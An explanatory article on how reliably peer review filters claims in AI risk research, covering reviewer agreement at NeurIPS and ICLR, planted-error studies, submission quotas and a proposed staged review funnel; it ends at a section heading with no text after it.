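# How reliably peer review filters claims in AI risk research

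## What peer review checks and how its reliability is measured

In peer review, researchers in a manuscript's field assess it before a venue accepts it. Scientists have relied on this process for so long that readers often take "peer reviewed" to mean "checked", especially if they could not check the work themselves. The amount of checking varies by venue, and AI risk research appears in an unusually wide range of venues.

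AI risk research covers the harms that AI causes or might cause. It includes both experiments on whether a language model will deceive its users and articles on who should pay when an automated system injures someone. Machine learning researchers, lawyers, economists and policy analysts all write it, and each group has its own publishing practices.

| Kind of venue | Who decides what appears there |
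|---|---|
| Machine learning conference (NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML) | Programme chairs, on the recommendation of area chairs, the senior reviewers who weigh the reports on each paper |
| Refereed journal | An editor, advised by outside reviewers |
| Student-edited law review | Law students, usually without outside referees |
| Fast open-access journal | An academic editor, or an invited guest editor for a themed special issue, advised by reviewers on short deadlines |
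| Preprint server, such as arXiv | Moderators, who screen submissions but do not referee them |
| Online forum | The author; moderators and readers respond afterwards |
| Company website | The company, which often built the system that the work describes |

### The path of a paper

A machine learning conference handles a year's papers in one batch, on a fixed calendar. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) set the full-paper deadline for its 2026 meeting at 24 September 2025.

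The organisers begin with a desk check. NeurIPS (2026) limits the main text to nine pages and requires authors to remove anything that identifies them, because authors and reviewers are not supposed to learn each other's names. A paper that breaks these rules risks desk rejection, which means the organisers turn it down without a decision based on full review. The desk check covers only form, so it does not catch false claims in papers that follow the rules. Anonymity is also not guaranteed. ICLR does not count a preprint under the authors' own names as a breach, and only recommends that reviewers ignore it if they see it.

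Reviewers then bid by marking the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers use those bids to help match papers to reviewers. NeurIPS acknowledges that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years, and it threatens to reject all papers by authors who collude with reviewers.

Reviewers for ICLR 2026 had from 10 October to 1 November to write their reports. ICLR asked them to answer four questions before recommending a decision: what problem the paper tackles, whether it motivates its approach well, whether it supports its claims, and how significant the work is. Only the third question bears directly on whether the claims are true. A reviewer may recommend rejecting a correct paper as unimportant, or accepting a shaky result because the idea is new and interesting.

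At ICLR, authors received the reports on 11 November and could respond until 3 December. They may add a revised manuscript and a few extra experiments to this response, called the rebuttal, and reviewers may change their scores after reading it. NeurIPS allowed five days for rebuttals in 2026, followed by two weeks of discussion, while ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, ran three rounds of at most 5,000 characters each. The area chair then weighs the reports and the exchange, may call the reviewers to a meeting if the paper is borderline, and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR's meetings were due to end on 10 December, eleven weeks after submission.

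Journals have no common submission deadline, so an editor reads each manuscript as it arrives and either returns it at once or chooses reviewers and sends it to them. In a trial that imitated the process of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, reviewers had three weeks and could recommend publication as it stood, publication after minor or major revision, or rejection (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). When an editor asks for revision, the new version often goes back to the same reviewers, sometimes more than once, so a journal paper can change more under review than a conference paper can in a few weeks. Outsiders usually see none of this. In his editorial *Peer review*, Smith (1997), then editor of the *BMJ*, called the process a black box into which authors send a paper and from which they later receive a verdict. ICLR, however, publishes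 its reviews and ratings, which is one reason researchers know so much about its reviewing.

Conference and journal reviewers do not normally repeat the work they review. NeurIPS encourages but does not require authors to submit their code, and accepts that some code will not run outside the authors' lab because it needs special hardware or proprietary software. Authors also fill in a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" answer is not typically grounds for rejection. ICLR tells reviewers that they need not read supplementary material, where code and extra results usually appear.

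Reviewers would not have time to check much more in any case. In a *BMJ* trial included in the 2016 meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) assume three hours for a conference review in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. That is enough time to follow an argument and notice a missing comparison, but not to retrain a model or go through raw data, which authors seldom send anyway. Smith listed fraud among the things that peer review had proved unable to detect. Much AI risk research is also hard to check because its results come from commercial models that their makers may change or withdraw, so reviewers have to take the reported numbers largely on trust.

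### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which independent reviewers of the same paper reach the same judgement, whether or not it is right. Validity is the extent to which the judgement tracks what it should, such as the truth of the paper's claims. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that if two committees both chose papers by counting their references, they would agree perfectly and choose badly. But when two committees reach opposite verdicts on a paper that deserves one verdict, one of them is wrong. Cortes and Lawrence add that if errors are unavoidable, some variation in them may be welcome, because a consistent error would exclude the same kind of paper every time.

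Researchers can measure reliability fairly easily, since they need only two judgements of each paper. Measuring validity requires a standard of truth to compare the judgements with, and for most papers nobody has one at the time of the decision.

For numerical scores the usual measure is a correlation. The Pearson correlation, *r*, is 1 when one reviewer's scores rise in a straight line with the other's across a set of papers, and 0 when there is no such relation. It ignores differences in strictness. If one reviewer gives four papers 8, 6, 5 and 3 and another gives them 6, 4, 3 and 1, *r* is 1, although with a pass mark of 5 the stricter reviewer accepts one paper and the more lenient one accepts three. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can count strictness as disagreement. In its simplest form it is

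ICC = variance between papers ÷ (variance between papers + variance among reviews of the same paper).

An ICC of 0.5 means that half of the variation in scores comes from differences between papers that reviewers agree about, and half from differences between the reviewers.

For accept-or-reject judgements researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa, which is agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

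An invented case shows why the correction matters. Two reviewers, A and B, each read the same 100 papers, and each accepts 14.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| A rejects | 10 | 76 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Suppose reviewers A and B each accept 14 of 100 papers, with 4 accepted by both and 76 rejected by both. They agree on 80% of the papers. If each had picked 14 papers at random, they would both accept about 2 (0.14 × 0.14) and both reject about 74 (0.86 × 0.86), so chance alone would produce about 76% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.17. Nearly all of the agreement comes from shared rejections, which are likely even by chance when both reviewers reject most papers; B accepts only 4 of the 14 papers that A accepts. If each had accepted 50 papers and they still disagreed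 on 20, expected agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

### How far journal reviewers agree

The general baseline comes from *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010). They searched for every study that had measured agreement between reviewers and found 84 from 1966 to 2008. They could use 48, which covered 19,443 manuscripts and supplied 70 coefficients. The 44 correlations of either kind had a mean reliability of .34, with a 95% confidence interval of about .28 to .40. The 26 kappas had a mean of .17, the same value as in the invented case above.

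The .34 figure may overstate reliability. Small studies reported higher agreement than large ones, which Bornmann and colleagues interpreted as publication bias. On their reading, a study of a few dozen manuscripts was published if its reviewers agreed, while a study that found low agreement needed a large sample to be published. In their model, reliability falls from .40 to .34 as a study grows from 100 manuscripts to 500. A calculation that gives large studies more weight puts the mean at .23. Studies that did not describe the rating scale also reported higher agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues took the omission as a sign of poor quality.

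Agreement did not differ detectably between the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences, and economics and law, although the economics and law group had only three coefficients. None of the four groups is computer science, and a third of the correlations concern abstracts, many of them conference submissions, so .34 is only an indirect benchmark for machine learning. Agreement does not look better at machine learning conferences. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in NeurIPS 2014 scores to opinions particular to one reviewer, and Arbuzov and colleagues put the correlation between two first readings of an ICLR 2027 paper at 0.19.

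In classical measurement theory, reliability limits validity. If reviewers' errors are independent of each other, one reviewer's scores cannot correlate with any underlying quality more strongly than the square root of the reliability, which is .58 for a reliability of .34. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises the reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of *k* reviewers' scores has a reliability of *k*·*r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one reviewer. Three reviewers at .34 each therefore have a joint reliability of about .61, and a fourth raises it only to .67.

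Some researchers deny that more agreement is the right goal. Bornmann and colleagues report the argument that editors choose reviewers for their differences, perhaps a specialist and a generalist, and that if all the reviewers agree, some of them are redundant. Reviewers who disagree about whether a result matters may each be telling the editor something useful, but they cannot both be right if they disagree about whether a proof holds. A single agreement score does not distinguish these two kinds of disagreement. There is also no obvious way to make reviewers agree more. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. They looked at factors including reviewers' experience and expertise, and most of the effects they found were small.

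### Planted errors

Reviewers may agree while all missing the same flaw, or disagree because only one of them noticed it. Measuring how well reviewers detect errors requires knowing beforehand where the errors are, so medical researchers in the 1990s and 2000s planted errors themselves.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. They randomly assigned the reviewers to different conditions to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. One group received the paper in the usual way and did not know it was part of a study. The 221 reviewers (53%) who sent a report commented on an average of two weaknesses, and neither hiding the names nor requiring signatures made a significant difference. Smith reports that no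 reviewer found more than five and 16% found none.

In a larger trial, Schroter and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials on organising clinical work, disguised their origins, and planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each. Of 1,256 reviewers, 609 agreed to take part, knowing that the papers belonged to a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of 607 of them, reports that they found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The errors were serious enough to warrant rejection, but at least three in ten reviewers of the first paper did not recommend it.

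Training reviewers made little lasting difference. After a workshop or a self-taught course, they found about one more major error in the second paper than untrained reviewers did, but roughly six months later there was no longer evidence of a benefit. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

These counts probably understate what some reviewers could see, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. One participant in a *BMJ* experiment later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had stopped after listing three fatal flaws and had offered to look further if the editors wished. But early stopping cannot explain the whole shortfall. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject the papers caught fewer errors than those who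 did. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject them noticed the biased randomisation, the flaw that reviewers caught most often.

An editor also reads more than one report, and three reviewers who each have an independent 29% chance of catching an error would together catch it about 64% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are easy for everyone to catch and others are hard for everyone. The *BMJ* papers were also reports of medical trials, with no code, model evaluations or proofs, so a detection rate of a quarter or a third can't be assumed to hold for machine learning.

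Researchers have since used this method to test AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader would have asked for. He did not give the papers to human reviewers, so the systems' results can't be compared with human performance on the same papers. He also did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of astrophysics and machine learning papers, includes a clean copy of each paper to detect them.

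For AI research, the closest evidence is on errors that remain after review. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They had it look only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the journal's papers had at least one flagged mistake that might change how a reader interprets the results.

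Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 errors they had planted. False alarms inflate the reported average of 4.66 errors per paper, and missed errors lower it. All 2,500 papers had been accepted, and the study gives no error rate for rejected submissions or for the same papers before review. Without one of those rates, nobody can work out how many errors reviewers had already removed.

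## Reviewer agreement at NeurIPS and ICLR

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees and counted how often they reached the same decision. ICLR has never run such an experiment, but researchers have fitted models to its public ratings to estimate what a second committee would have decided.

### The two NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees review the same 170 of 1,678 submissions. They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered every subject. Authors wrote a rebuttal to each committee, and a paper was accepted if either committee wanted it. Before the results came out, Lawrence guessed that the committees would disagree on 20% of the papers, Cortes guessed 25%, and the median forecast on a public prediction site was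 about 30%.

Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the remaining 43 (25.9%). The forecasts had been about right, but Cortes and Lawrence recall that the result still surprised many researchers, because public discussion focused instead on the fact that each committee had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

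Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the larger repeat they ran as programme chairs in 2021, when NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122 submissions. Reviewers did not know that some papers had a duplicate under review, while submitting authors learned of it just before the first reviews arrived. At that point 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration.

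| 2021 | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Kappa follows from the table in three steps. The committees agreed on 99 + 580 papers, so observed agreement is

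679 ÷ 882 = 0.770.

The first committee accepted 206 ÷ 882 = 0.234 of the papers and the second 195 ÷ 882 = 0.221. Two committees choosing at random at those rates would both accept a share of 0.234 × 0.221 = 0.052 and both reject 0.766 × 0.779 = 0.597, so expected agreement is 0.649. Then

kappa = (0.770 − 0.649) ÷ (1 − 0.649) = 0.121 ÷ 0.351, or about 0.34.

The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.33. Leaving out the 118 withdrawn papers, on which no committee reached a decision, lowers the 2021 figure to 0.31. These values are higher than the mean of 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals, but that mean measures agreement between single reviewers, whereas a NeurIPS committee's decision draws on three or four reviewers, a rebuttal and an area chair. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of 0.38 for three journal reviewers combined. By that estimate, NeurIPS committees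 agree with each other about as well as panels of three journal reviewers would.

The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, which means that about half of the accepted list would change in a rerun. Both committees rejected two thirds of the papers, so those appear on neither list. Each of the 203 disputed papers appears on exactly one list, and the two lists have 401 places between them, so disputed papers fill 203 ÷ 401, or 50.6%, of the places. In general, the share of the list that would change is the disagreement rate divided by twice the acceptance rate, here 0.230 ÷ (2 × 0.227). A conference with the same disagreement rate that accepted half of its papers would change only 23% of its list. If two committees had chosen at random at NeurIPS's acceptance rate, 77% of the list would have changed, so the reviewers agreed more than chance would produce, though only weakly.

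NeurIPS spotlight and oral selections are even less consistent than its acceptance decisions. Among the papers that two committees reviewed independently, one committee recommended 29 for a spotlight or oral presentation and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Area chairs consider breadth of interest as well as scores, which may explain some of the disagreement. A spotlight is probably not much stronger evidence of a paper's quality than an ordinary acceptance.

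Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the area chairs of disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers the area chair considered the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as a spotlight, because it judged that each had a fatal flaw. The experiment covered a tenth of the submissions, so the whole conference might have had about forty such papers, each with roughly an even chance of being accepted by a single committee. That suggests a second committee would have caught perhaps twenty fatally flawed papers among the more than two thousand accepted, though an estimate from four cases is little better than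 a guess.

Agreement was particularly low on whether a paper raised ethical concerns that needed a separate review, a question close to AI risk research. The two committees flagged 23 and 22 of the duplicated papers, with three in common, which gives a kappa of about 0.11.

For 50 papers in the 2021 experiment, authors replied only to the reviewers of the copy with the better scores. This would tend to make the two decisions differ more often, so the true disagreement rate may be slightly lower than the measured one. The effect is probably small, since only two of those 50 papers were accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier since 2014, but the 2014 sample was too small to rule out an increase. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of the papers accepted in 2014 would have been accepted again in a rerun.

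### What happened to the 2014 papers

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the 2014 NeurIPS review scores had predicted how often the papers were cited. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers published later or posted online, and for those the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

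Part of the contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. But reviewers' confidence in their own reports had a correlation of 0.25 with citations within the same 414 papers, so citations were partly predictable. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence partly reflects how clearly a paper is written, and that clear papers attract citations. Citations are also a poor measure of truth, since a mistaken result on a topic of public concern can be cited often. The follow-up therefore shows how well reviewers foresee influence, but gives little evidence about whether they can spot a false claim.

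### Five years of ICLR ratings

Arbuzov and colleagues studied ICLR's first-round ratings, those that reviewers give before reading the authors' replies, for the five conferences from 2023 to 2027. In their model each paper has a quality, *s*, and a reviewer who reads the paper perceives

*x* = *s* + *e*,

where *e* is an error that differs from one review to the next. Quality has a variance of 1 across papers. The error has a variance *v*, which they call the review noise. The reviewer then converts *x* into one of the ratings on the form. Two readings of a paper share *s* but have separate errors, so the correlation between them is 1 ÷ (1 + *v*). With a noise of 1 it would be 0.5. For ICLR 2027 the estimated noise is 4.21, and the correlation is 0.19. Nobody can observe *s* or *e* directly, but the ratings reveal *v*, because high noise makes the ratings of a single paper vary a lot compared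 with the differences between papers.

They then simulated each year's conference with that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews per paper. The simulated conference accepts the top 32% of papers by average rating, about the share that ICLR accepted in 2024 and 2025. A paper "belongs" on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by quality. A rerun sends the same papers to new reviewers.

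| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Reviews per paper | Levels on the rating scale | Correlation between two readings | Accepted list that belongs | Accepted list that a rerun returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 6 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 56.4% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 6 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 6 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 53.6% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 6 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 52.4% |
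| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 4 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 47.0% |

Random selection would give 32% in both of the last two columns. Even at the 2023 conference, which had fewer than 5,000 papers, a third of the accepted papers did not belong on the list. At the 2027 settings, the conference also rejects a quarter of the papers in the top tenth by quality, compared with 13% at the 2023 settings. These shares could be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for acceptance, but the model applies the same noise to every paper, although scores differ between research areas.

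One of the stated purposes of ICLR's reviewing is to give non-experts a sign of credibility when they make policy or business decisions that depend on research. By this estimate, that sign has weakened for two reasons.

From 2023 to 2025 the review form and rating scale stayed the same. The variance among a paper's ratings fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, but the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. The share of ratings at 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 about 60% of all ratings were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the acceptance threshold. When papers are rated that closely, ordinary differences of opinion between reviewers decide more of the outcomes. The ratings alone can't show whether the new submissions were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give top marks.

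At ICLR 2027, reviewers rated papers on a four-level scale instead of the previous six-level one, and by 6 November each paper had about three reviews instead of four. Arbuzov and colleagues changed one setting at a time and found that fewer reviews account for 2.5 to 3.1 of the 5.4 points that the list lost between 2026 and 2027, and the coarser scale for 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which they counted first. Higher noise explains only 0.7 points.

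The coarse scale does harm because it produces many ties. Three ratings from 1 to 4 can produce only ten different averages. In the simulated 2027 conference, 17% of the papers score above 2.33, and another 21% score exactly 2.33, for example with two 2s and a 3. To accept 32% of the papers, the conference has to fill the remaining 15 percentage points from the tied 21% using something other than the score. The simulation chooses among them at random. ICLR's area chairs read the reviews and the papers, so the real loss is smaller if they choose well. ICLR will not announce its 2027 decisions until 9 December 2026, so the 2027 row describes only a simulated list.

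In this model, "quality" means the judgment that a paper's reviewers share, so if they all like polished figures, polish counts as quality. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) tested this in a similar simulation fitted to the NeurIPS experiments, where presentation swayed every reviewer in the same direction, with half as much variance as quality. A rerun then accepted 56% of the originally accepted papers instead of about 50%, but papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% by quality got in 66% of the time instead of 75%. A striking claim about AI risk could sway reviewers in the same way, and the ratings would not reveal it.

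### Why rebuttal raises agreement

Reviewers agree much more at the end of the process than at the start. In 2025, among papers that stayed in the process until a decision, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper was 0.15 before the rebuttal and 0.33 after it. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%, and were most likely to raise ratings that were lower than the paper's others. Reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other ratings.

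About three papers in ten had a single low reviewer. ICLR accepted 53% of these papers when that reviewer raised the rating and 19% when the reviewer did not. Reviewers who raised their ratings may have misunderstood the paper until the authors replied, or they may have given way to persistent authors or to colleagues who liked the paper. The scores would look the same in either case.

To isolate the effect of reviewers giving way, Arbuzov and colleagues replayed the score changes in a simulation. Each simulated rating changed by the same amount as a randomly drawn real rating that had the same starting value and was a similar distance from its paper's other ratings. Although no simulated reviewer learned anything new about a paper, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three fifths of the real increase. The share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The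 conference has a fixed number of places, so each paper that a raised score moves onto the list pushes another off. Only a third of the papers added belonged there, compared with half of those removed.

The replay leaves out what reviewers learn from a rebuttal, so it can't show that rebuttals make selection worse in practice, but it does show that a rise in agreement is no evidence of better selection. The NeurIPS experiment supports the same conclusion. If discussion brought reviewers closer to a shared assessment of a paper, two separate committees should also move closer together, but the correlation between their average scores only rose from 0.575 before the discussion to 0.586 after it. Some authors' uneven effort may have hidden part of a real gain.

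A lone low score deserves particular attention when the question is whether a claim is true. If three reviewers each independently had a 29% chance of catching a flaw, the rate seen in the *BMJ* trials, about two thirds of the flaws caught would be found by only one reviewer. The reviewer who finds a flaw will therefore often be the outlier, and the outlier is the reviewer most likely to change their score.

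### Is the lottery growing?

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, applies a similar model to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and finds no robust trend. Huang uses the final ratings, after rebuttal and discussion, and adds a rule that predicts acceptance from the average and spread of a paper's scores. Two simulated committees of the size ICLR used each year disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, about the same as at NeurIPS.

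Disagreement does appear to rise if the committee size is held at two reviewers, from 23.0% in 2017 to 30.3% in 2025, with a slope of 0.62 percentage points a year. Huang traces about two thirds of this slope to withdrawals. Authors who expect a rejection increasingly withdraw before the decision, and by 2025 they withdrew a quarter of the papers. Most of these papers had low scores, and two committees would both have rejected them, so removing them leaves a larger share of contested papers. When Huang puts the withdrawn papers back, the slope drops to 0.21 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

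Huang's method underestimated disagreement when tested on the 764 papers that both NeurIPS committees decided in 2021. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of them, but the method gives 21.9% for committees of four and 24.0% for committees of three. One likely reason is that it treats agreement formed in discussion as agreement about the paper. Another is that its simulated area chairs follow a fixed rule, whereas real ones vary. There are also only nine yearly figures, so a modest trend would be hard to detect.

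Both sets of findings can be true because they describe different stages of review. They agree closely on final ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate noise of 1.34 for the final ratings of 2025, which converts to a correlation of 0.43, the same as Huang's figure for that year. They too find no trend in final ratings from 2018 to 2025. The decline they report is in first-round ratings, given before reviewers have seen each other's opinions. Reviewers start further apart relative to the differences between papers, and more of them change their scores afterwards. Among papers that reached a decision, 19% of ratings changed in 2023 and 31% in 2025. Withdrawals can't explain the first-round decline, since Arbuzov and colleagues counted rated withdrawals wherever the records allowed. Removing them would have raised the 2025 noise estimate from 3.58 to 5.08. Huang's series also ends before the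 2027 conference, where the largest drop occurs.

The first reading has become less informative, but the final scores are as consistent as before. Whether the final decisions have become worse depends on how much of the later change in scores comes from reviewers learning something, which can't be determined from public scores. Duplicating the reviews would at least measure whether a second committee would reach the same decisions. Repeating the NeurIPS design at ICLR with 882 papers, three reviews per paper and three hours per review would take about four working years of reviewers' time, compared with an estimated 188 for the first round of ICLR 2027.

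### Limits on who may submit

Conferences have begun limiting submissions because that first round takes so much work. Submissions to ICLR grew by 68% between 2025 and 2026, while the reviewer roster that ICLR reports grew by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, of which only one may have no author qualified to review, meaning that none has published at a major venue. ICLR deletes excess submissions at random until everyone is within quota. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) records a limit of 25 papers per author at the computer vision conference CVPR. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adopted an annual quota for each author in July 2026, after its submissions had tripled in a year.

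ICLR's cap of 20 papers per author affects hardly anyone. Fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded that number in the previous year, and ICLR says a much smaller cap would have been defensible. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests that caps mostly shorten author lists. A team can leave a senior author who has reached the cap off a paper and still submit it. At ICLR 2025, the most prolific author appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than seven.

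The limit on newcomers does more, but it targets a small group. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people with several such papers. These papers make up about 8% of all submissions, and each author may still submit one. In the NeurIPS-based simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of reviewing time. Authors who entered in the latest cycle make up 29% of the simulated pool and lead 76% of the blocked papers. The rule does not improve the set of accepted papers, because reviewing is so noisy that a past acceptance is weak evidence of ability.

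This last result depends on the simulation's assumption that newcomers are as able as everyone else, which may be wrong. ICLR reports that it desk-rejected a quarter of the 2026 submissions without a qualified reviewer and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. If those outcomes reflect the quality of the papers, the rule filters out more weak work than the simulation allows for. Even so, it can't reduce reviewing by much, since ICLR 2027 had both quotas in force and still reviewed more than twice as many papers as the year before.

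A much tighter quota could make authors choose which papers to submit. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026), which compares quotas with submission fees, cites research finding that authors' rankings of their own ICML papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. When papers become easy to produce, a fee that holds back as many submissions as a quota can price some authors out entirely, while a quota lets each author submit their best work. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, a limit of two papers per lead author cuts reviewing time by 24% but also keeps about 6% of the papers in the top 3% from reaching a reviewer. The benefit depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best, but at NeurIPS 2021 co-authors ranked their joint papers differently about a third of the time.

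### Making authors review, and buying more reviews

Conferences have also tried to recruit more reviewers. At ICLR, an author on three or more papers must review at least six, and every submission with a qualified author must have one who will review at least three papers. Authors who don't deliver their reviews may lose their own submissions. ICML can impose the same penalty on reviewers and area chairs, and gives free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers.

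ICLR's reviewing duty does not guarantee enough reviews for every paper. A paper needs about three reviews, so an author on ten papers creates a demand for thirty but owes only six. Co-authors may cover the rest, but one qualified author can be the designated reviewer for several papers, and papers without a qualified author supply no reviewers. The duty has probably helped the pool of reviewers grow. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that ICLR's list of reviewers grew from 8,950 in 2024 to 18,325 in 2025, when a reviewing duty was in force, while submissions rose by 60%. The 2025 ratings give little sign that required reviewers were careless, since reviewers of the same paper differed no more than the year before and reported the same confidence. However, ratings would not reveal reviewers who agree because none of them read closely, and the use of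 AI to write reviews makes that harder to judge.

Adding reviews improves reliability only a little at this level of noise. In the ICLR model, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 3 ÷ (3 + 4.21), or 0.42, and a fourth review raises it to 0.49. Reaching 0.8 would take about 17 reviews of every paper. Bringing the 2027 papers up to the previous year's 3.9 reviews each would take some 33,000 more reviews, or about 50 working years on top of the 188, and would raise the share of accepted papers that belong on the list from 58.5% to 60.8%. Going back to six rating levels would recover about 1.6 percentage points without adding reviewing time, assuming reviewers used the finer scale as carefully as the coarse one. In related evidence from Huang, regrouping 2021 scores into the four levels ICLR used in 2020 makes the estimate of reviewer agreement about two fifths less precise.

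### The staged funnel

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that conferences should filter submissions in stages instead of giving every paper the same treatment.

1. An AI system reads each paper in full and turns back the 200 that are worst on form and basic soundness. It does not judge the idea.
2. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, called a gist, which sets out the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence offered. The authors correct it. Each submission supplies one author as a reader, who puts sets of ten gists in order from best to worst. Twenty readers see each gist.
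3. The 300 highest-ranked papers get three full reviews each. Reviewers check whether the paper delivers what its gist claims, and a confirmed flaw removes it. The conference accepts 245.

Sorting takes six minutes per gist, or an average of 1.6 hours per submission. Full reviews take two hours each and add an average of 1.8 hours per submission. The total is 3.4 hours, compared with six hours if every submission received three full reviews. If a full review takes three hours, as assumed for ICLR, the funnel would take about 87 working years for the 2027 papers. This excludes the half hour authors need to check each gist, which would add up to ten more years.

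The funnel also selects much better in the simulation. With reviewers as noisy as ICLR's in 2027 and a quarter of the papers accepted, it selects 76% of the best quarter, compared with 57% for three reviews on a continuous scale and 53% for ICLR's actual scale and review counts. The improvement comes from having twenty quick judgements of each paper instead of three slow ones.

Under the system that Arbuzov and colleagues propose, seven papers in ten would receive no written review. Its success depends on how well readers can judge a paper from its gist, which nobody has measured. In their simulation, a place in a sort is as informative as a full review, though sorts three times as noisy still beat the present system. The main precedent is encouraging. For five cycles, the ALMA observatory has had applicants rank one another's proposals in sets of ten, and their rankings varied about as much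 as the independent scores of expert panels. But a telescope proposal describes planned work, so its readers do not have to decide whether results are real. Readers who are competing for the same places also gain by ranking rivals low, and Arbuzov and colleagues have not tested their defences against that.

The funnel poses a further difficulty for AI risk research. It favors claims that sound important, because the final ranking depends mostly on the gist, which contains what the authors claim. Three people reading the paper would still have to check whether the claims are true, and they would presumably miss as many errors as they do now. However, the funnel would free enough hours, compared with the first round of ICLR 2027, to give each finalist about 15 more. A conference could use those hours to have someone run the authors' code, if the authors had supplied it.

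## Invented references and AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

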